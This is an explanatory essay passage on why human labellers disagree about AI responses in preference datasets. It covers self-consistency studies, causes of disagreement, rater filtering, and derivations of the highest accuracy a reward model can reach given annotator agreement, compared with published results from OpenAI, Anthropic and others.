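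Four labellers chose the first summary and three the second, so two of the seven picked at random would agree only 43 percent of the time. A labeller who notices both faults still has to decide which is worse, so more careful reading would not settle the disagreement. OpenAI told labellers that capturing the essence of the post mattered more than accuracy, but warned that there were no fixed rules for trading one off against the other. The researchers picked this pair from ten close splits because it illustrated the trade-off well, so we can't infer from it how common such pairs are.

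The two responses in a pair may become harder to tell apart as models improve. Labellers agreed on 70.8 percent of pairs from the larger summarisation model before RLHF and on 60.4 percent afterwards. The second figure has a wide margin of error, so the drop could be due to chance, but the researchers also agreed with each other least on pairs from models trained with reinforcement learning. These comparisons matter in training because a reward model has to tell the policy's better responses from its worse ones.

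People sometimes disagree about which response is better even when one has been edited to improve it. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve existing summaries with small edits, then showed both versions to other people without saying which was edited. These people preferred the edited version about 85 percent of the time. The rate was 89 percent when the edit had lengthened the summary, but only 76 percent when it had shortened it. The labellers evidently cut some material that other readers wanted.

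### Repeating one's own choice

Two people who choose differently don't necessarily want different things, because the same person may also choose differently on another day. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Converse, which found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion and answered anyway. Preference datasets can rarely be checked for this inconsistency, because the same person seldom judges the same response twice.

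*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a small study, measured how often people agree with their own earlier judgments. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one from a model with access to stored facts about them and the other from the same model without those facts. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called a response "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better." The researchers considered the slight preferences so unreliable that they left them out when training and testing their reward model.

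We might have expected more stable choices, since these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. But the figure is imprecise, with a standard error of at least 5 points for 75 pairs. The scale also included "about the same", and a switch from a preference to a tie counted as a change. If half of the 24 changes were switches to a tie, and half of those would have matched the original preference under a forced choice, the rate would have been 76 percent instead of 68.

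If a person makes their usual choice on each pair 80 percent of the time, they will choose the same response on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes who are equally inconsistent would also agree on 68 percent of pairs. An agreement rate of 73 percent between two people therefore doesn't show that their tastes differ. To show that, researchers would have to find that people agree with themselves more often than with others on the same pairs.

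A study of a related task hints that people may disagree because they have stable but different standards. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They repeated their overall rating exactly in 16 of 24 cases and were within one point in the rest, but the correlation between different annotators' overall ratings was only 0.47. However, 24 repeats are few, the two measures are not directly comparable, and rating similarity is different from choosing the better response.

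Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which people score responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

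The researchers attributed 57 percent of these cases to people having no real preference, as with the greeting, and another 32 percent to preferences that people formed on the spot. The answer about the rapper, for instance, can seem balanced or evasive depending on what comes to mind. In 9 percent, such as the repeated prompt, the annotator seems not to have read the response properly or to have misunderstood the task. These shares depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. They also don't measure how often people are inconsistent, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency. People can also change their scores without changing which response they prefer. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still rank the responses in the same order.

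### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues sorted the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause. They built a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset. The table shows the share of diverging pairs with each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows different readings | 20 | 22 |
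| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal because of the model's limited abilities | 4 | 4 |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20 | 0 |
| Factual and other errors | 14 | 24 |

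Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words about things to consider and another wrote 53. Either could be what the user wanted. Other disagreements came from underspecified prompts. When a user asked for a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the software in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators with the same tastes could disagree about that pair because they understood the request differently, and a follow-up question to the user could have clarified it.

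Disagreements over safety and types of refusal appeared only in MultiPref, so the mix of causes depends on the prompts and responses in a dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14 percent of diverging pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. Even in those pairs, the annotators may not have been careless, since two people can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

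That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The taxonomy lists differences between responses that could divide people. It doesn't show that a particular annotator generally prefers short answers, or would choose the short one again next week. Two annotators choosing almost at random between a long and a short response could produce the same split, and someone looking for a cause would probably name length. The definition of "diverging" also excludes pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where random choices are most likely. The causes aren't always easy to identify, either. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 further pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.

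InstructGPT's reward models were slightly less accurate at predicting the choices of new labellers than those of the labellers who supplied the training data. This is better evidence that some differences between people are lasting. Random mistakes on one set of pairs wouldn't help a model predict choices on another, so the original labellers must have had habits that the new ones didn't fully share.

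Ghafouri and colleagues describe another lasting difference between annotators, caused by the wording of the task. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could be consistent in their own choices, so having them repeat the same comparisons would not reveal the problem. If the developer had one of these meanings in mind, clearer instructions would remove this disagreement.

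### More judges, more care and discussion

If some disagreement is random, combining several people's choices should cancel part of it. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair, to get as many labelled pairs as possible. On the pairs with several labels, a single labeller agreed with researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common choice among three labellers did so 77 percent of the time. On summaries from the small model, the rate was 78 percent for single labellers and 84 percent (± 3) for groups of at least three.

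The rise from 72 to 77 percent with majority voting shows that some of the disagreement can be removed, but not how much, because two quite different assumptions fit it almost equally well. The first is that all the disagreement comes from random mistakes. If everyone, including the researchers, picks the generally preferred summary 83 percent of the time, two people will agree on 72 percent of pairs, and the majority of three will agree with a researcher on 78 percent. The second is that many pairs have no generally preferred summary. If 40 percent of pairs are pure toss-ups, and people pick the preferred summary 93 percent of the time on the others, two people will again agree on 72 percent of pairs, and the majority of three will agree with a researcher on 75 percent. The observed 77 percent lies between the two predictions and is not precise enough to distinguish between them.

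Discussion had a much bigger effect. After researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95 percent of the time, up from 73 percent on the small model's summaries. Some of the original disagreements were presumably oversights that a colleague could point out. But people who have just discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently, and some may have deferred to a colleague. These researchers also worked on the same project and had written the standard for a good summary. Strangers discussing a joke or a political question might understand each other and still disagree.

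Agreement is also related to how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded people's reading as they compared responses, and found that annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses at least twice. Re-reading may catch mistakes, and going back and forth may be a sign that the responses are hard to separate. The study only observed these habits, so it doesn't show whether asking people to re-read would make them agree more often.

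More care and extra judges won't help if all the labellers misunderstand what the developer wants. Stiennon and colleagues changed their methods because labellers and researchers had often disagreed in an earlier OpenAI project. The labellers in that project liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the resulting model produced summaries that they rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. A majority vote among those labellers would have confirmed their shared preference. In the later project, detailed instructions and regular feedback brought labellers' judgments closer to the researchers'. This is an improvement if the researchers have defined the task. But if the aim is to learn what the public likes, training labellers to agree with researchers can remove the differences that the data should record.

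### Removing inconsistent raters

Another remedy is to drop the people whose judgements are least consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts in the PluriHarms dataset. In that dataset, 100 people rated how harmful a helpful answer to each prompt would be on a 100-point scale, rather than choosing between two responses.

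Nor does "inconsistent" mean here that somebody changed their mind about the same prompt. The researchers used LLMs to group the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings.

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general, which the researchers take as a sign of a stable view. But a theme can contain both mild and serious prompts. An annotator who rates a question about privacy law at 5 and a request for help with stalking at 95 would get a high ratio if both counted as privacy, even though both ratings are reasonable.

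To see how this affected the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They did this with all the annotators, with the more consistent half, and with the less consistent half. Compared with using everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6 percent. Some prompts also have ratings so close to 50 that leaving out any half of the annotators could flip their verdicts. Repeating the test with random halves as a baseline would show how many of the 17 flips are of this kind.

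The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Dropping the other half, if the two are equal in size, would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. Random errors largely cancel out over many prompts and people, so a gap of that size suggests that the two groups differ in something lasting, such as how strictly they judge harm or how they use the scale. If so, filtering would remove a more lenient view along with any careless ratings.

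PluriHarms contains a more direct sign that individual people's ratings are unstable. It includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, and the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Three pairs are too few to show how often wording matters in general, and the researchers decided which prompts were equivalent.

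It would also be hard to identify inconsistent people in advance. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained very little of the inconsistency ratio, which varied more between themes than between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this ratio would produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried a similar filter, leaving out the workers who agreed with them least, but it did not improve their reward model's accuracy. Dropping labels in which workers expressed low confidence lowered accuracy, so even hesitant choices contained some information about which summary people preferred.

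## How does disagreement limit the accuracy a model can reach?

A model can predict people's choices more often than two people agree with each other, because it can always pick the more popular response, while each person sometimes picks the less popular one. For labels like InstructGPT's, on which two people agreed 72.6 percent of the time, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach is between 72.6 percent, if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs, and 83.6 percent, if it is spread evenly over all of them.

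### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A over response B, and one annotator picked at random supplies the label. Without information about that annotator, the best predictor always picks the more popular response, and it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two annotators picked at random both choose A or both choose B with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, the best predictor is right 80 percent of the time, but two annotators agree only 68 percent of the time.

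Both figures depend on how lopsided the vote is. Write u = |2p − 1|, which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all choose the same response. Then

max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + u) / 2

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + u²) / 2.

Averaging over all the pairs in a test set gives the ceiling C and the agreement rate R:

C = (1 + mean of u) / 2

R = (1 + mean of u²) / 2.

Since u lies between 0 and 1, u² is never larger than u, so R cannot exceed C. There is also a limit in the other direction. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the mean of u is at most the square root of the mean of u², which is √(2R − 1). Together,

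R ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

The highest accuracy a model can reach is therefore at least as high as the rate at which annotators agree with each other. The table shows which mixtures of pairs produce the lowest and highest values of this limit, for InstructGPT's agreement rate and for a lower one.

| Agreement rate (%) | Lowest ceiling (%) | Mixture that gives it | Highest ceiling (%) | Mixture that gives it |
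|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.6 | 72.6 | Everyone agrees on 45.2% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest | 83.6 | 83.6% of people prefer the same response on every pair |
| 65 | 65.0 | Everyone agrees on 30% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest | 77.4 | 77.4% of people prefer the same response on every pair |

In the first mixture, predicting the majority choice gives a model no advantage over a person, because every pair is either evenly split or unanimous. In the second, every pair has a minority that a person is sometimes in, so a model that always predicts the majority choice matches other people's labels more often than a person does. The ceiling can exceed the agreement rate by at most 12.5 points. This happens when every pair splits people 75 to 25, which gives a ceiling of 75 percent and an agreement rate of 62.5 percent.

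Real preference data probably fall between these extremes. Meta's annotators, for example, called some responses significantly better and others only negligibly better, so their pairs weren't all equally contested, but they also didn't split cleanly into certain pairs and 50-50 ones.

### The claim that agreement is the maximum

Some models have scored higher than the agreement between annotators, although many researchers have written that this is impossible. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen identified 20 such systems, described in six papers, on tasks that included recognising terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. They also quoted six other papers, some by prominent people in language processing, that called agreement an upper limit. None of those six cited a source for the claim, and neither Boguslav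 and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

These counterexamples are weaker than they look, because most of them compare different measures. The systems were usually scored by F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Agreement was usually measured by kappa, which subtracts chance agreement. The two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but not when they choose between "lying" and "truthful". Boguslav and Cohen also argued that the results were not due to chance, because system scores and agreement were strongly correlated across the 20 cases. But they had kept only the cases in which the system's score was higher than the agreement, and that selection would produce some correlation even in random numbers.

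Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) avoided this problem in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* by simulating the annotators and using the same measures for annotators and model. In their first experiment, each item was a single number x drawn from a standard normal distribution, and two annotators independently labelled it 1 with probability σ(x) and 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 of these labels and used it to predict the labels of 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

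The formulas above predict almost exactly this result. With balanced labels, kappa between two annotators equals the mean of u², and kappa between the best predictor and an annotator equals the mean of u. For these simulated items, the means are 0.17 and 0.35, which correspond to an expected agreement between annotators of 58.7 percent and an accuracy ceiling of 67.5 percent.

Both simulated annotators followed the same rule, so they could also represent one person labelling everything twice. A model's accuracy can therefore also exceed the rate at which a person agrees with their own earlier choices. In the small study where people repeated 68 percent of their choices three days later, a model that knew each person's usual choice could have matched up to 80 percent of their choices.

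In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how much the annotators' thresholds differed and how random their choices were, hid from the model some of the information the annotators used, and tried adding noise to the model's predictions. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its lead grew when the annotators' thresholds differed more, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model's predictions were noisy. The eighth had no such noise, but the annotators were very consistent, had identical thresholds, and relied heavily on the hidden information.

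That last case resembles a reward model that misses something people can see, such as an error in a proof. Such a model can score well below agreement, and Richie and colleagues suspect that researchers came to believe in the limit partly because most older models scored well below it. The belief is not entirely wrong, because low agreement does lower the highest accuracy a model can reach. If two people agree on only 55 percent of pairs, no predictor can match more than 66 percent of single labels.

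### Comparing people with the right answer

The agreement rate between annotators also limits how accurate they can be. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that each question has a true answer that nobody has recorded. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. If one annotator being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, this probability is at least the product of their accuracies. The average annotator's accuracy is therefore at most the square root of the average agreement rate. For 72.6 percent agreement, the limit is 85.2 percent.

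With only two possible answers, two annotators also agree when both are wrong, and accounting for this lowers the limit to 83.6 percent. This matches the highest possible ceiling in the table above. If we define the right answer to a preference pair as the response most people prefer, a random annotator gives it with probability max(p, 1 − p), so the average annotator's accuracy equals the ceiling.

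Xu and colleagues used their upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy to look for models that outperform people. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was 87.9 percent, or 90.4 percent by a more cautious calculation, and the best model matched 91.9 percent of the combined human labels. On a test of whether a text is positive or negative, the limits were 93.9 and 96.0 percent and the best model scored 97.1 percent, but the test set was much smaller and they were only 62 percent confident in the result. No model exceeded the limit when the same task had five grades of sentiment.

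To conclude that these models outperform people, they must also assume that where the combined human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. They checked this on artificial tasks with known answers, such as naming the most common colour in an image of 20 to 40 shapes. This assumption is riskier for reward models, which can learn their annotators' mistakes, such as choosing responses with dead links. A reward model's agreement with those annotators' labels would then overstate its accuracy.

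### The Bradley-Terry case

For InstructGPT's labels, the inequality leaves a range of about 11 points for the ceiling. We can narrow it by assuming a distribution for the gaps between the paired responses' true scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that distribution determines both the agreement rate and the ceiling.

Sun and colleagues calculate how often an annotator's label favours the response with the higher true score, assuming that true scores follow a normal distribution. This rate is also the ceiling on a model's accuracy, because the best predictor always picks that response. In one setting, they find that about 67.5 percent of labels are correct. They say that each response's score has a variance of 1 in this setting, but the difference between two such scores would then have a variance of 2, and their printed formula would give 72.5 percent. The 67.5 percent figure is right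 if the difference itself has a variance of 1, as in Richie and colleagues' first simulation. The table applies this assumption to all four of Sun and colleagues' results and adds the agreement rate for each.

| Standard deviation of the score gap | Agreement rate (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 58.7 | 67.5 |
| 1.4 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| 2.0 | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| 3.2 | 77.9 | 84.3 |

An agreement rate of 72.6 percent would require a standard deviation of about 2.3, which would put the ceiling on accuracy at about 80 percent. This ceiling is a reasonable single guess for InstructGPT's labels, though it depends on the normal distribution as well as the Bradley-Terry model.

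Sun and colleagues multiply the score gap by a number that represents the annotators' ability to tell good responses from bad. Doubling this ability has the same effect on the labels as doubling the spread of the scores. The ceiling on accuracy therefore depends on both the annotators and the responses, and it falls when the responses become more alike. At the 60.4 percent agreement that OpenAI found for summaries after RLHF, the ceiling is between 60.4 and 72.8 percent.

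### Ceilings for majority labels

So far each label has been one person's choice. If it is the majority choice of three people instead, the ceiling rises wherever people lean towards one response. When 80 percent of people prefer A, the majority of three will be A with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If 80 percent of people prefer response A and each label is the majority vote of three people, a predictor that picks A matches the label 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when one person provides the label. With five people per label, it would match 94.2 percent of the time. Extra votes don't help when people are evenly split, because the majority is then as unpredictable as a single vote.

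The range of possible ceilings therefore gets wider. If two people agree on 72.6 percent of pairs, the ceiling against majority-of-three labels could be as low as 72.6 percent, if all the disagreement comes from evenly split pairs. If every pair is equally contested, the ceiling is 92.8 percent. A model could score 85 percent on these majority labels, even though that is above every possible ceiling for single labels at the same agreement rate.

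### Correcting for labels flipped at random

Some researchers want to know how often a model would match the choices people meant to make, leaving out slips. This is easy to calculate if the slips are completely random. Suppose that careless clicks flip 20 percent of the labels, regardless of which pairs they are or whether the model is right about them. If the model has accuracy a on the unflipped labels, it matches a recorded label either by being right about an unflipped one or by being wrong about a flipped one:

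measured accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a.

A measured accuracy of 70 percent then means that a = 0.5 / 0.6, or 83.3 percent. In general, if f is the share of flipped labels,

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f).

The corrected accuracy is very sensitive to f, the fraction of labels that people flip. If the measured accuracy is 70 percent, the corrected accuracy is 75 percent when f is 10 percent and 100 percent when f is 30 percent.

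The correction depends even more on the flips being independent of the model's errors, which is doubtful, because people and models probably both struggle with close pairs. Suppose that half the pairs are clear and have no flipped labels, while people flip 40 percent of the labels on the other half. The overall flip rate is still 20 percent. A model that is 90 percent accurate on the clear pairs and guesses at random on the close ones will match 70 percent of the recorded labels. It also matches 70 percent of the labels as they were before any flips, so the correction would overstate its accuracy by 13 points.

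The correction also has no meaning for differences in taste. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, neither label is a flipped version of the other. An agreement rate doesn't separate slips from differences in taste, so it doesn't give a value for f.

### Estimating a ceiling from votes

Researchers can estimate a ceiling more directly if several people have judged each pair. The obvious method is to take the share of raters who sided with the majority on each pair and average it. With few raters this comes out too high, because some response will get more votes even if the population is evenly split. Suppose that five raters choose by tossing coins. Out of 32 equally likely outcomes, 20 are splits of 3–2, 10 are splits of 4–1, and 2 are unanimous. The average majority share is

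(20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0) / 32 = 0.6875.

The method gives a ceiling of 69 percent for a pair on which nobody could predict the next vote correctly more than 50 percent of the time. The ceiling would be 75 percent with three raters and still 60 percent with fifteen.

One remedy is to count how often two raters agree, which isn't biased in this way, and apply the inequality. Another is to hide one rater's vote, predict it from the majority of the others (tossing a coin if they tie), and repeat this for every rater. This correctly gives 50 percent on coin-flip pairs, but it tends to underestimate the ceiling on other pairs because the majority among a few raters doesn't always match what most people prefer. The true ceiling should therefore lie between this figure and the average majority share, apart from sampling error.

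In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers compare images from four generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The designers voted 5–0 on 17.3 percent of the 4,320 pairs, 4–1 on 36.1 percent, and 3–2 on 46.6 percent. The paper gives two accuracy ceilings for models trained to predict the panel's choices, 74.1 and 76.7 percent, depending on the method used to calculate them.

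Zhu and colleagues describe the first as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But they calculate it by dividing the larger number of votes by five, so it is the average majority share, and each designer's own vote helps to decide the majority they are compared with. The difference is largest on 3–2 splits, where the other four are tied 2–2 for each designer in the majority and are 3–1 against each designer in the minority. A true leave-one-out test therefore gives 30 percent on these pairs instead of 60, and 60.2 percent overall instead of 74.1.

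The second ceiling is the accuracy an ideal model would reach if it were right on every 5–0 and 4–1 split and guessed on the 3–2 splits. On pure coin flips, this method also gives 68.75 percent, because 12 of the 32 possible outcomes are 5–0 or 4–1 splits by chance. The method can also set the ceiling too low. If 70 percent of designers prefer an image, a model that picks it will be right on 70 percent of the 3–2 splits, not half.

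Both published ceilings are therefore only 5 to 8 points above what random votes would produce. The gap looks larger in the paper because it lists the average majority share for random voters as 0.625, but the probabilities in its appendix give 0.6875.

The vote splits imply that two designers agree on 57.6 percent of pairs, so no model could match more than 69.5 percent of individual designers' choices. But Zhu and colleagues score their models against the majority vote of five designers, where the ceiling could be anywhere from about 60 to 83 percent. They warn that an accuracy above 78 percent on these data would be suspect, probably a sign that test pairs had leaked into training. Because the ceiling could be higher than 78 percent, someone who followed this advice might reject a model that had legitimately done well.

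*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) checks a similar estimate. It tests automatic measures of speech quality against listeners' preferences between recordings of synthetic speech. Its "human ceiling" is the share of listeners who sided with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority. This ceiling was 76.4 percent for recordings from four commercial systems, with fifteen listeners judging each pair.

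Choosing the clear pairs after seeing the votes raises this figure further. If a clear majority meant at least 11 of 15 votes, for instance, the chosen pairs would show an average majority share of 76 percent even if every listener had voted by coin flip. Asonitis and colleagues therefore also split each pair's fifteen listeners into two random halves and compared the halves' majorities. The majorities matched only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance, compared with 81 percent on a corpus of older systems with audible faults.

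The 53 percent gives a rough ceiling on accuracy. If every pair were equally contested, listeners would typically split about 56 to 44. A perfect predictor would then match 56 percent of individual votes and about 67 percent of fifteen-person majorities, well below 76.4 percent. If listeners were instead unanimous on a few pairs and evenly split on the others, both ceilings would be 53 percent. The best single measure of speech quality scored 52.8 percent on these recordings, which could be close to the best possible result even though it is far below 76.4 percent.

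On the corpus with audible faults, the human ceiling of 88.7 percent was too low. Three of the automatic measures exceeded it, and the best reached 90.9 percent. This was possible because the labels for that corpus came from averaged ratings, which are easier to predict than one listener's opinion.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that raters judge independently, so agreement rates measured after a discussion can't be used. Raters' judgments can also be correlated without discussion. If every rater sees the same response on the left, and raters tend to favour the left, they will agree more often for a reason unrelated to the responses.

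The raters must also come from the same population as the people who label the test set. If one group always preferred the longer response and another always preferred the shorter, two people from different groups would never agree. Yet a predictor could match every label in a test set labelled by only one of the groups. Even among InstructGPT's labellers, the held-out group's agreement of 77.3 percent gives a different range for the ceiling, 77.3 to 86.9 percent.

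The ceiling applies to any predictor, including one that reads both responses together. A reward model scores each response separately, which can keep its accuracy below the ceiling. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of three scores can match the majority on all three pairs.

Finally, the ceiling applies only if the predictor has no information about who gave the label. Suppose that half of all annotators always choose the shorter response and the other half always choose the longer. The agreement rate and the ceiling are both 50 percent, but a predictor given each annotator's preference would be right every time. Under the assumptions that Sun and colleagues use to derive the Bradley-Terry model, all disagreement comes from differences between annotators, since each annotator would always repeat the same choice. If the same amount of disagreement came from slips instead,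 the ceiling would be the same, but identifying the annotator wouldn't improve accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether their designers belonged to factions with different tastes. They looked for prompts on which the panel's majority preferred image A to B, B to C, and C to A, because they expected factions to produce such cycles more often than random voting does. The cycles were no more common than chance on any of the nine criteria, and significantly rarer on four, so the team concluded that there were no factions. But if three designers share one ranking of the images and the other two share the opposite ranking, the majority always agrees with the three, and no cycle appears. The test therefore can't rule out this kind of division, in which knowing the designer would be most useful.

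## Have reward models reached the ceiling?

Reward models have probably not reached the ceiling, though they may be closer to it than a score of 70 percent suggests. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's summarisation project, a reward model mispredicted about 29 percent of labellers' choices on one set of summaries. Roughly 4 to 10 of those 29 percentage points were the model's error, and no predictor could have avoided the rest.

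### A coincidence in the InstructGPT figures

InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4 percent of the choices of familiar labellers, and two of those labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. The ceiling on accuracy for these labels is somewhere between 72.6 and 83.6 percent, so coming close to the agreement rate does not show that the models had learned everything they could from the labels.

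Two very different reward models could both score 72.4 percent. If everyone agreed on 45.2 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, a model would need to be right on 99.6 percent of the unanimous pairs to reach that score, and a perfect model would score only 0.2 points higher. If instead, on every pair, 83.6 percent of people preferred the same response, a model could reach 72.4 percent by picking the popular response 83.3 percent of the time. It would pick the less popular response on about one pair in six, as a typical labeller does, and a perfect model would score 11 points higher.

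We can't tell from the two published percentages which of these is closer to the truth. It would help to know whether anyone can predict a labeller's choice better than one other labeller does.

### One labeller, several labellers and a model

Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having groups of at least three labellers predict the choice of a labeller outside the group. The table shows how often each predictor matched one labeller's choice, with standard errors. The two reward models had 6.7 billion and 1.3 billion parameters.

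| Summaries compared | Another labeller (%) | Group of labellers (%) | Larger reward model (%) | Smaller reward model (%) | Rule: pick the longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, small model | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 74.4 ± 2.0 | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 54.4 ± 1.3 |
| Reddit, larger model | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 73.1 ± 2.9 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 56.9 ± 0.6 |
| Reddit, larger model after RLHF | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 66.0 ± 7.6 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |
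| News, larger model | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 66.5 ± 1.3 | 64.8 ± 1.4 | 62.4 ± 1.4 |

The larger reward model did about as well as one labeller on all four kinds of summary, and the group of labellers did better than both. None of the group's four leads over the model is convincing by itself, but their precision-weighted average is about 4 points, with a standard error of about 2 if we treat them as independent. The comparison is also inexact, because the model's figures probably rest on more pairs than the group's. The model's figures mostly have much smaller standard errors, and the group's can include only pairs that several people judged.

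On summaries from the small model, 68.6 percent agreement allows a ceiling anywhere from 68.6 to 80.5 percent. The ceiling would be 68.6 percent if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, and a group would then predict no better than one person. It would be 80.5 percent if all pairs were equally contested, in which case a group of three would match another labeller 74.4 percent of the time and a larger group would do better still. The actual group matched 74.4 percent of the time, and apart from sampling error, the ceiling can't be lower than that. It was therefore probably between 74 and 80 percent, which puts the larger reward model 4 to 10 points short of it.

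The same pattern appears in comparisons with researchers' choices. On the small model's summaries, the larger reward model agreed with researchers 78 percent of the time (± 3.9), the same rate as a single labeller. Groups of labellers agreed with researchers 84 percent of the time.

On summaries of news articles, the reward model matched 66.5 percent of human choices, close to a labeller's 66.9 percent, even though it had trained only on summaries of Reddit posts. But always picking the longer summary matched 62.4 percent, so a rule that doesn't use the article came within five points of a labeller. On Reddit summaries, where the researchers had restricted length, this rule did much worse and the reward model beat it by more.

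### Other comparisons with individual people

Anthropic's reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than its crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. Learning from many people evens out individual mistakes. But Bai and colleagues compared them on only about 320 pairs, so the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set. And the crowdworkers' rate was easy to beat, since they agreed with researchers only about 63 percent of the time.

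The same paper reports a wider gap on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model chose the intended response 86 percent of the time, while people in a separate study by Google averaged 75 percent. A reward model can therefore beat a typical individual at recognising the responses Anthropic considered better. The result doesn't show how close the model was to a ceiling, because a majority vote among those people might have scored higher than their individual average.

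*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study with many more participants, found a similar result for an LLM judge. It measured whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions. The judge, OpenAI's o3, started each response at ten points and deducted points for listed faults. In addition, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses, with about five assessments per response. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32.

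Part of this difference comes from the measure. Alpha penalises a person who is consistently stricter than the rest, even if they rank the responses in the same order. The average used to score o3 also included one more person than the average used to score each individual, so it was slightly less noisy. Still, when the researchers examined disagreements between o3 and the crowdworkers, they tended to side with o3, and suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. Checking responses against a list of faults also suits a patient reader better than a hurried one. Choosing the better of two open-ended answers is less mechanical, so o3's lead may not carry over to preference pairs.

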